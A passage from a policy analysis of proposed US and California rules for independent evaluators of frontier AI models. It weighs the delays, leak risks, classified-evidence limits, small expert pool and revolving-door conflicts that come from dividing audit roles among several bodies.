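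"Audit" can now mean a week of questioning a chatbot or months of reading internal logs, and a developer can satisfy the accord with either. If California defined the term, companies would have a benchmark that neither they nor the Commerce Department had written. But evaluators would still sign contracts with the companies they assess, a gap that Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who was behind the state's two new laws on evaluators, has pointed out.

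### What dividing the roles would cost

A law that creates new bodies takes time to have effect. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would have a year from the first licence before they had to hire an IVO. Even if the Under Secretary issued a licence on the day the rules came out, no assessment would be compulsory for about 18 months. Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months either. Kalkar and colleagues cite a figure that leading developers release a new model about every two months, so nine models could come out in that time.

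The delay to each release is easier to manage. Bidding, choosing an evaluator and settling objections could take weeks if the fund repeated them for every model. The fund could assign an evaluator to each developer for a year, so that these steps were done before each model was finished. The evaluator would then come to know the developer's staff well, which could weaken its independence, and the fund could rotate evaluators to limit this.

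Dividing the roles among more bodies raises the risk that confidential information will leak. Under the plan from Kalkar and colleagues, an unreleased model's full report could reach an evaluator, the designation body and a regulator, with parts of it going to an arbitrator and a review panel. As a hypothetical example, if each holder has an independent 2% chance of a leak in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is about 4% with two holders and 11% with six. The plan would limit this risk through security checks, controlled reading rooms and loss of licence for carelessness. Its tiers of access would also help, because the fund administrator would see nothing and the standards bodies would see nothing that identified a company.

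Some of the evidence is classified, which may rule out private evaluators for some questions. Gottheimer, who has a bill to promote, argues that outside testers lack the security clearances and capacity to replace government reviews. He is probably right for now about chemical and biological weapons. The roles could still be divided for those tests, with one agency testing and another reviewing the record, if both had cleared staff.

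The most serious problem with dividing the roles is the shortage of people. The field depends on a few small groups such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Their staff know the developers' staff, often share their view of the risks, and may have worked for them or hope to. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, calls on California to strengthen its system of outside evaluation. By the time it came out in November, one of its writers had moved to Anthropic and one of its advisers to OpenAI. Such moves are ordinary and don't discredit the report, but they show how closely the people who design the checks are connected to the companies that would be checked.

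Random assignment works less well when so few evaluators are qualified. With three evaluators and a developer that releases six models a year, each evaluator would be assigned to that developer about twice a year. The developer could no longer dismiss an evaluator, but it could still offer one a job. Rules on shareholdings and side contracts, which several of the proposals include, don't address an evaluator's hope of being hired. Waiting periods before an evaluator can join a developer do, but they make the work less attractive to the people it most needs.

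Every new body would also recruit from this pool. Standards writers, licensers, reviewers and arbitrators all need to understand the tests, so filling these roles would take people away from testing. Separating the review of methods from the running of tests takes the most experts, and it is also the split most relevant to a body that judges its own standards.

Dividing the roles reduces the conflict of interest but also shifts some of it to the licensing body. If an independent verification organization (IVO) misses a danger, the licensing body has to explain why it licensed that IVO. If many IVOs miss the same danger, it has to explain the standard they all followed. It therefore has some reason to treat the first miss as bad luck.

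One provision of the July FRONTIER Act could deal with this. It would have GAO report every year on the market for IVOs and on their independence from the AI industry. It does not require GAO to assess whether the IVOs are independent of the office that licenses them, or whether that office's requirements catch the dangers they are meant to catch. Adding those two questions would require a sentence in the bill and some cleared staff at GAO, but no new body.
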